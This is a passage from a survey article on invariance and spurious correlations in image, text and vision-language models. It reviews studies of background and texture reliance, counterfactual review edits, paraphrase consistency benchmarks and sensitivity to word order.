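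Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes after software had removed the original object and filled the gap. They ranked the mismatch between object and scene by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the two classes. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew in all 35 networks they tested, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The drop from the closest matches to the most distant was about 9 to 19 points, and a decline remained after they accounted for the object's size, position and the sharpness of the pasted edges. When the scenes contained no object, six representative networks still picked the missing object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time on average.

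For a minority of scenes, mostly human surroundings rather than nature, accuracy rose instead of falling as the mismatch grew. The curves also had a different shape when mismatch was measured using the meanings of the class names.

Unedited photographs avoid the problem of realism. CounterAnimal, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP networks do markedly worse when the surroundings are unusual. But the two sets of photographs show different individual animals, and may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the drop cannot be attributed to backgrounds alone.

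All these tests assume that the object determines the label, which is reasonable for a dog but less so for some other ImageNet classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) used software to remove the main object from photographs and listed classes that networks could still recognise easily, including snorkel, volleyball and geyser. A snorkel is still a snorkel away from the sea, but it is unclear which parts of a geyser photograph count as background.

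### Altered texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50's top answer for that picture was "Indian elephant". People mostly go by shape in such pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely too much on texture.

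Such a picture combines features of two classes, so its label is a matter of convention. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the editing spread the second animal's texture over the background and carried over some of that animal's colours and contours. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

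Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much of the network's original accuracy remained. This avoids conflicting labels, but relies on the object still being identifiable. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 28% when the researchers cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%.

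By the researchers' own measures, such a filter leaves about half of the texture, whereas shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. So although the experiment shows that networks need local shape, it probably understates their reliance on texture. Networks for medical images also relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. An invariance to texture that suits photographs of animals could therefore be harmful in other fields.

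### Generated images and vision-language models

Generative models can produce a whole new scene, which avoids pasted edges but gives less control over what else changes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used generated scenes to test how well vision-language models answer questions about images. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for a misleading feature in each image, such as an umbrella on a sunny day in a question about the weather. For each feature, they used Stable Diffusion to make ten images with it and ten without, all with the same correct answer. People checked that the images fitted their descriptions. The two sets can still differ in more than that feature, because Stable Diffusion made them from separate descriptions.

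The researchers kept 124 features that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. They then tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 51% of the questions correctly when the misleading feature was present, compared with 82% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would give 41%. Such features can therefore mislead many models, but the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the features for their effect.

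Removing the background has had opposite effects on different models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects rose from 62% to 71% without the background, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that a scene helps models identify an object that belongs there and distracts them from one that does not. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) got the best results by blurring the background, which weakens distractions but keeps some of the context.

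Training can reduce this reliance. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated images with misleading features. Its accuracy on features it had not seen in training rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percentage points. They suggest that models need such shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. The model may instead have learned to reject the answer suggested by the most obvious feature, because that answer was wrong in every training image.

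## Changing words in reviews: which words the label depends on

Replacing a word in a review is easier than replacing the background of a photograph, but the effect on the label is harder to determine because it depends on the surrounding words. In Eisenstein's example "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Yet both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with positive labels in the same dataset.

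### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that both correlations are spurious. They hold that in any task that requires language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means p(y | word) = 1/2 for every word.

Their reason is that context can reverse any word's contribution. A negative review can contain "amazing" in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews reflects which phrases reviewers happen to favour, and a program that exploits it has learned about reviewers' habits rather than how words combine into meanings. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for someone who only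 wants accurate predictions.

They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common with both labels in an unbiased source, but whoever collects the data discards each negative review containing it with probability r and draws another. For every positive review with the word that enters the dataset, 1 − r negative ones do on average, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r).

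If r is 0.5, the probability is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect but does not remove it. If a word occurs n times with a share p̂ of positive labels, that share is (p̂ − 0.5)/(0.5/√n) standard errors from 50%. A share of 55% is one standard error away after 100 occurrences and ten after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A great many words were correlated with a label, including "for" and "to". A network trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. Given only a single word, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly correlated with that label than for 50 weakly correlated ones.

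### A grammar for restaurant reviews

Eisenstein's reply uses the artificial grammar mentioned earlier, in which every review consists of a dish, a verb phrase and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. The grammar starts by choosing the dish and the intended sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
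| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α = 0.6, the four probabilities are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, so 80% of the reviews that name pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, because it leaves the verb phrase and the adjective unchanged. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a model that learned to rely on the dish would do worse than guessing.

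The grammar then puts the sentiment into words. A positive review contains "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative one contains "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If both β₊ and β₋ are 1/2, each of these four phrases appears in a quarter of the reviews:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | Positive | Negative |
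| "wasn't" | Negative | Positive |

Half of the reviews with "delicious" are now positive, as are half of those with "was", so neither the adjective nor the verb phrase predicts the label on its own. But changing either one always flips the sentiment. Lack of correlation between a word and the label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the label to be invariant to that word.

The balance that Gardner and colleagues ask for is also very unusual. In this grammar, it requires α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. If reviewers seldom use negation, with β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8, then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, even though nobody has discarded any reviews. Balance in a larger grammar requires more such coincidences, so Eisenstein expects almost every word in real text to be correlated with the label.

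Gardner and colleagues' condition is still useful for designing tests of language understanding, since a model can pass such a test only by combining words. But it is a poor guide to which words a model should ignore. For that, Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that correlate with the label but, under a plausible causal account, could be changed without changing the label. These correlations are the most likely to break down in other data, because tastes in food vary more between groups of reviewers than the meaning of "delicious" does.

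### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, by Joshi, Pan and He, separates two kinds of words that researchers have called spurious. It uses two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when another word that fits the context replaces the word in question.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different label produces the label in question.

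The name of a film's director has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so the sentiment is invariant to it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it often reverses the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on what it negates.

Training a model to be invariant to "not" is therefore a mistake. Such a model gives "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" the same output, so it gets at least one of them wrong. In Eisenstein's grammar, a model that ignores both the dish and the verb phrase can only use the adjective to predict the label. With β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8, it labels 85% of the reviews correctly on average but mislabels every review that contains "wasn't". If both values are 1/2, it does no better than guessing.

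Joshi and colleagues found the same kind of damage in experiments on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. They tested two features. The first was a pair of exclamation marks, irrelevant to the label, that they had added mostly to sentence pairs with one label. The second was the share of words that the two sentences have in common, which affects the label in combination with other features. They erased each feature from a network's internal representation until a simple classifier could no longer detect it. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced it on sentence pairs that went against the usual correlation between overlap and label.

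Testing a model is also harder for features of the second kind. To test for reliance on a director's name, we can replace the name and check that the output stays the same. Removing "not" should usually change the output, so we have to keep "not" and change other words, which may introduce new difficulties. For example, HANS is a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. One network correctly classified 94% of the MNLI pairs that shared most of their words but in which the first sentence did not imply the second, and 56% of similar pairs from HANS. However, HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the gap does not measure reliance on overlap alone.

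### Reviews revised by people

Readers know which words matter in a given review, even though word counts cannot show it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected this knowledge by paying people to edit reviews:

1. They drew 2,500 film reviews from the IMDb dataset, half positive and half negative.
2. They showed each review to two workers, who had to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily.
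3. They read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.
4. They kept one revision for each review, which left 2,440 pairs after they dropped 60 reviews without an acceptable revision.

Training on both the original and edited versions of reviews removes correlations between the label and words that the editors left unchanged. If "horror" appears in a negative review and the editor keeps it, the word appears once with each label. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors for simple classifiers trained on either version alone, but not for those trained on both.

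The table shows test accuracies for a support vector machine, which here adds up a weight for each word, and for BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of other text:

| Training reviews | Word weights, original | Word weights, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
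| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Training on the mixture instead of the same number of original reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two points and raised it on revised ones by 33 and 9 points. Some of this gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time. But the mixture also improved BERT's accuracy on unedited text, by 5 points on Amazon reviews, 4 on Yelp reviews and 4 on Twitter posts.

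An edit shows one set of changes that reverses the label, not every word the label depends on. When two people edited the same review, their changes only partly overlapped. Of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed 26% on average, and 16% in the longest reviews.

Edits can also leave correlations between words and labels in place. Gardner and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that edits remove these correlations if, for each word, half of the edits flip the label. In another set of edited IMDb reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before. This is expected when editors keep inserting words such as "great" to make reviews positive. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where typically 43% of edits flipped the label, nearly all the correlations disappeared. By Eisenstein's standard, the correlation with "great" that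 remains in the reviews is legitimate, because the sentiment depends on that word. But it still allows a model to count favourable words without following the sentence.

The benefit also varies between tasks. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), cited by Veitch and colleagues, found that adding revised pairs to SNLI did not improve generalisation. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) object that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites that still resembled the original reviews, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on human edits.

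### Does the text cause the label?

We can look for signs of counterfactual invariance in ordinary data, without edited examples. Veitch and colleagues show that the sign to look for depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

In film reviews with star ratings, the reviewer's opinion comes first and the text explains it, so the label causes the text. The predictor should be invariant to the film's genre. Suppose that 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, compared with 40% for horror films. A perfect predictor will label 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews as positive. Its output is therefore correlated with genre, even if changing the genre of a review would never change the output. Among positive reviews alone, its output does not depend on genre. In general, if f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then f(X) is independent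 of Z among examples with the same label Y.

Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The predictor of these votes should be invariant to the review's sentiment. If people who buy books write more favourable reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily, sentiment and helpfulness are correlated because of the product. An invariant predictor uses only features of the text that sentiment does not affect, perhaps the amount of detail. If these features have the same distribution in favourable and unfavourable reviews, the prediction f(X) is independent of the sentiment Z overall.

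It need not be independent among reviews with the same label. Unfavourable reviews are less often about books, so they benefit less from generous voters. Those that still get many votes will tend to be more detailed than favourable reviews with as many votes. (The rule changes if the correlation comes from how someone selected the reviews. If the correlation is also purely spurious, the comparison within each label is again the right one.)

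Either condition can be used as a training penalty, but the wrong one can make a model less invariant. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether a product was tagged "Clothing", a case where the label causes the text, and wanted the prediction to be invariant to sentiment. They tested this by swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives. Penalising dependence within each label made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, whereas penalising overall dependence made them more sensitive.

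Passing the right check does not prove invariance, because the check compares groups of reviews rather than two versions of the same review. The direction of causation can also be unclear. Eisenstein points out that the label causes the text if the writer had it in mind while writing, but the text causes the label if an annotator chose it after reading.

### Edits written by language models

Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision, which took about five minutes. Language models can write many more edits for the same money, but a person or a program still has to check whether each edit changed the label.

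Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked 90 people to label texts that five language models had edited to reverse the label. People judged the label to have changed in 42% to 73% of the edited film-review sentences, depending on the model and the prompting method. The researchers also tested 15 models as judges. Models unrelated to the one that wrote the edits, and not trained on the dataset, came closest to the human results. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points in the share of labels they counted as reversed. Judges trained on the dataset were generally the most accurate on unedited examples but often agreed poorly with people about edited ones.

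In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model repeatedly revises a text, using feedback such as a classifier's confidence, until the classifier's prediction changes. The edits show what the classifier depends on, which may differ from what the label depends on. If the classifier treats "horror" as a sign of a bad review, deleting that word may be enough to change its prediction, even if the review is still negative.

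The edits were nevertheless useful for training on film reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on original texts, with and without edits. For the iFlip edits, it gives the best result in each column among six kinds of feedback:

| Edits added to the training data | Original film reviews | Film reviews revised by people | SNLI pairs with first sentences revised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
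| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| Written by people | 92.7% | 91.3% | 50.9% |
| iFlip | 93.1% | 90.9% | 33.0% |

On the sentence pairs, only the human edits helped.

A review can also have several labels, one for each aspect of a product. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", reversing the opinion of the screen should leave the opinion of the battery unchanged. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, use automatic checks to reject edits that change the opinions of other aspects or introduce contradictions such as "poor and smooth". They kept 69% of the edits. According to a classifier, the intended opinion changed in 92% of these and the other opinions stayed the same in 91%. Without the check on other aspects, the 91% fell to 70%.

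Other edits are meant to preserve the label while removing a feature that a model may wrongly rely on. For *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer examined 100 such edits that a language model had already accepted. The feature was gone in 98. The label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 sentence pairs. A perfect classifier would therefore change its answer on a tenth of the sentence pairs and wrongly appear to depend on the removed feature.

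Edits can also make a model's predictions depend less on a feature without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) average a model's predictions over versions of a text that differ only in that feature. In one experiment, models learned to classify biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were one gender and 95% of the paralegals were the other.

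If occupation and gender affect separate parts of the text, an ideal model trained on these data multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for one gender and divides them by 19 for the other. If the rest of a biography fits both jobs equally well, the model gives "attorney" a probability of 95% or 5%, depending on gender, and the average is the correct 50%. If the rest of the text makes "attorney" 80% likely, the two predictions are 98.7% and 17.4%, and their average is 58% instead of 80%. Simple averaging therefore ranks the biographies correctly but gives inaccurate probabilities.

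Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus change the gender in each biography and tested the models on data with the correlation reversed. They measured how often a model correctly ranks two random biographies, one from each occupation. Averaging raised this from 27% to 91%, close to the 94% for models trained on balanced data. The calculation relies on each rewrite leaving the description of the job unchanged, and the method works only if someone has already identified gender as the feature to ignore.

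## Rewording and reordering sentences

Any rotation of a digit image can be built by repeating an infinitesimal rotation, called the generator. Paraphrase has no generator because text cannot be edited by infinitesimal amounts. The smallest edit changes one character, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

Rewordings also rarely form a group, because many of them cannot be undone. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that turn active sentences into passive ones and back. The passive-to-active rule needs a phrase that names who acted, so it cannot apply to "The window was broken". *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 text edits, includes one that joins neighbouring words. This edit cannot be reliably reversed either, because "nowhere" may have started as "now here" or "no where".

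Small shifts in meaning add up too. Replacing "a few" with "some", then "several", then "many" changes little at each step, but "many" does not mean the same as "a few". A sentence therefore has no clear-cut orbit of paraphrases, and someone has to judge each rewording.

### Judging whether the meaning survived

Human judgment is the usual standard for whether a rewording keeps the meaning, but people are slow and can overlook a changed condition. Grammar rules are fast and consistent, but they are based on form, not meaning. A rule for passives turns "Everyone here speaks two languages" into "Two languages are spoken by everyone here", which can suggest that everyone speaks the same two. Round-trip translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, loses distinctions that the other language does not make. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the sentence may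 come back with the wrong pronoun. Round-trip translation also doesn't test whether the meaning has changed, so its output still has to be checked.

Most recent studies use language models both to write the paraphrases and to check them. When paraphrasing, the models make some errors that people seldom would. *VWEN* (2026) reports that a model told to paraphrase Vietnamese questions answered 23% of them instead, and that the automatic score for meaning overstated how well such outputs preserved it. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrases, six of which broke off mid-sentence. The paper also describes a paraphrase that did part of the arithmetic, replacing "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3". This keeps the correct answer the same but makes the problem easier.

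Language models can be too lenient when they judge rewordings. In one example from Tran's paper, the judge accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is unlikely to have the same answer. Judges can also be inconsistent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between a judge's verdicts when the researchers reworded its instructions, so the judge may lack the invariance to rewording that it is supposed to measure.

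Tran measured how often a judge found that each kind of edit preserved the meaning. The rate was 100% for layout changes, 74% for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms, and 15% for control edits that deliberately changed the content. Tran also recorded how many characters each edit changed, because a judge's approval means little if the text has hardly changed.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

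Systematic tests of this kind go back to CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, modelled on the way engineers test ordinary software. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises its three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks one ability on simple examples.
- An invariance test makes a change that should preserve the label, such as a typo, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
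- A directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the prediction in a known way.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that an invariance test doesn't need correct answers, because it compares two outputs with each other. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

Kostić and colleagues applied the idea to 23 language models and separated changes of words from changes of structure. For the first, a language model replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a grammar program found where a rule applied, such as the one for passives, and a language model carried out the change. They used three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD (questions whose answers appear in a given passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). The average losses were:

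| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 percentage points | 1.64 percentage points |
| SQuAD (overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 percentage points | 2.72 percentage points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on surface wording than on an abstract grasp of language. Their own example from MMLU suggests another explanation, which is that the rewriting replaced technical terms needed to answer the question. The question asks which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes "Expectancy-value", the name of a rival theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who had learned the theories by name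 might also get this version wrong. The instructions were to keep technical terms, but the paper reports no human check that the rewriting did so.

On SQuAD, the instructions required keeping the exact words of the answer, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than changes in sentence structure did. This is consistent with altered answers causing part of the loss on MMLU, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The larger models lost more on MMLU, but this doesn't necessarily mean that size makes models more sensitive to rewording. Two of the smallest models scored only 13% and 26% on the original questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

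A drop in accuracy after rewording can mean that the model lacks an invariance or that the rewording changed the question. To find out which, researchers could give both versions to people who know the subject. If these people's accuracy also falls, the rewording has changed the question.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more carefully. They used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to reword each question several ways, and discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged the meaning to be the same and a second program found that the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people then examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

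The researchers tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with random variation in the answers switched off. They compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. These are some of the outcomes on two sets of factual questions (TruthfulQA and SimpleQA) and one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy of most common result | Questions where the two results differ | Questions with any conflict between wordings |
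|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 18% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |

Accuracy hardly moves because the changes cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers changed. Other studies found the same pattern. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models for pathology images, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

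On the factual benchmarks, a model could decline to answer, so some conflicts in the table are between answering and declining rather than between a right answer and a wrong one. Qwen-3 1.7B was right on only about 1% of SimpleQA, so most of its conflicts there must be between a wrong answer and declining.

The last column is also sensitive to faulty rewordings. On GSM8K, human judgments differed from the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs. If 7.6% of rewordings are faulty and the errors are independent, a question with eight rewordings has a 47% chance (1 − 0.924⁸) of having at least one faulty one. The most common result is a safer measure, because one faulty rewording seldom changes it.

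Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that a stronger model, GPT-5, also accepted. The share of questions where the two results differ barely changed for weak models such as LLaMA-3 8B (from 13.7% to 13.1%). For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. Rewordings that altered the problem may therefore account for between a third and a half of the apparent instability of these two models. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable.

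*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found no reliable effect of rewording. The study asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or a watercolour painting when rain starts to fall on both. A language model reworded all 285 questions. Two other models then checked each rewording for equivalent meaning, unchanged conditions, natural English and a real change of wording, and accepted 262.

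Across the four models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points. The share of questions with at least one such answer in four attempts changed by −5.7 to 0 points. All eight 95% confidence intervals include zero, but some are wide. For Jev 1.13, the interval for the share of answers runs from −22 to +10 points, so it does not exclude a large effect. Li and colleagues say the result doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

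Li and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Faghih and colleagues, because they compared rates over the whole set of questions, and such rates can stay the same while individual answers change. However, rewording can also change averages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' positions on a political questionnaire in different languages. Most of the differences between languages that it discusses persisted when the questions were reworded, but a 2.1-point difference for GPT-3.5 disappeared.

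### Training for consistency

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark of questions that are sensitive to rewording. Two language models each paraphrased about 31,600 multiple-choice questions, giving three versions of each, including the original. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered every version with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the roughly 10,300 questions that this model answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two versions, but not for all three. Because the questions were selected this way, scores on the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. The share of questions kept, about one-third, is not a clean estimate either, because a single mistake caused by the order of the options could decide whether a question qualified.

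Choi measured the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a question across the three versions, then tried to reduce it through training. The training examples included instructions to restate the question, paraphrase it and verify that the same option was still correct. On the general knowledge questions, the average standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22 to 16 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly. On mathematics, it fell from 26 to 20 points, but accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

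A lighter remedy is to have the model write its own paraphrases before it answers. When Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but they also declined to answer less often and made more mistakes. For Qwen-3 8B, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and wrong ones from 48% to 76%.

### Stability and sensitivity together

A program that answers "B" to every question is perfectly stable under paraphrase. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency, but only together with correctness, to rule out such trivial solutions. The same problem arises in a model's internal features. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, therefore call a feature invariant only if it stays stable under paraphrase and still differs between meanings.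 They look for directions v in the space of features with a large value of

λ(v) = (average squared change along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared change along v under paraphrase).

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested both properties in nine models that score how well a caption fits a photograph. Lee took 40,000 photographs, each with five human captions, and used rules to alter the captions in two ways. Paraphrases added a phrase such as "In this image" or made small changes to grammar and wording. Flips replaced one word so that the caption named a different object, colour or number.

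Let s(I, c) be a model's score for image I and caption c. The test measures three things:

- the average size of s(I, c) − s(I, c′), where c′ is a paraphrase, which should be small;
- the average of s(I, c) − s(I, c″), where c″ is a flip, which should be large and positive;
- how often the original caption scores higher than the flip, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Change under paraphrase | Drop after a flip | Original scores higher |
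|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 54% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 65% |
| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47% |

A test with paraphrases alone would rate SigLIP large almost as highly as OpenCLIP. The flips show that SigLIP large's scores are stable partly because they hardly change even when important words do. A flip changes OpenCLIP's score five times as much as a paraphrase does, but it changes SigLIP large's score less than a paraphrase does.

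Lee suggests that the difference comes from training. The CLIP models learn to rank captions against each other, while SigLIP learns to score each pair of image and caption separately. But SigLIP models are good at naming the objects in photographs, so it is odd that one of them does no better than chance at telling "dog" from "cat" in a caption. The test may instead have fed captions to these models incorrectly. The rules for flipping captions also ignore the photograph, so a flipped caption can still be true. For example, if a dog and a cat share a sofa, "a dog on a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa" are both true.

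Even the better models detected some changes more reliably than others. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption higher than the altered one 96% of the time when the alteration changed an object, 83% when it changed a colour, and only 67% when it changed a number. When Lee reworded a caption before changing a word in it, the model's overall rate dropped from 87% to 75%.

### Shuffled words

Changes of word order are easier to describe mathematically than paraphrases. The rearrangements of n words form a group with n! members, and anyone who knows which rearrangement was applied can undo it. But the meaning of an English sentence is not invariant under this group. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but mean different things, and most other orders of those words are meaningless.

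*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), by Sinha and colleagues, studies how models handle shuffled versions of sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Strictly, shuffled pairs have no correct label, because a meaningless sentence implies nothing. A model might reject them as meaningless or try to reconstruct the original sentences, which people find difficult. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it gives every shuffled pair the same label as the original. Models from around that time behaved much like bag-of-words models. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) summarises evidence that networks based on BERT almost always kept their answers when words were shuffled.

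This invariance is in the model but not in the language. If a network can label most pairs in a dataset correctly while ignoring word order, few of those labels can depend on it. A dataset would need many pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" to penalise a model that ignores order, just as an image dataset would need photographs of cows on sand to penalise a model that relies on the background.

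Later work supports this reading. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* trained networks to mark shuffled text as invalid. The networks became highly sensitive to word order, even on a dataset they had not seen in training, so nothing in their design prevents them from using it. The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) cites studies in which models trained on shuffled text still performed well, but also a 2020 study in which shuffling made models worse at predicting a missing word.

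Newer models can also extract answers from shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) examines how well models extract the final answer from written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Scores were between 62% and 90% after the researchers shuffled the words of the reasoning, and below 3% after they replaced the words with random ones. The result doesn't show that models can reason without word order, because extracting an answer is easier than solving the problem when the text already contains most of the solution.

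Word order matters more to meaning in some languages than in others. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) contrasts English and Chinese, which require a strict order, with Hungarian, Japanese and Latin, which are more flexible. In Latin, "canis felem sequitur" and "felem canis sequitur" both mean that the dog follows the cat, because the word endings show who follows whom. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) found no significant difference between flexible-order and fixed-order languages in how well models cope with shuffling. Each language's vocabulary and the way the software splits words into pieces mattered more.

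## Which sounds listeners hear as the same word

Unlike a typed word, which has the same letters whoever types it, a spoken word produces a different sound wave every time. Listeners still seldom have trouble recognising it. Since about 1950, researchers have looked for something in the sound that stays the same, and they call the difficulty of finding it the lack of invariance problem.

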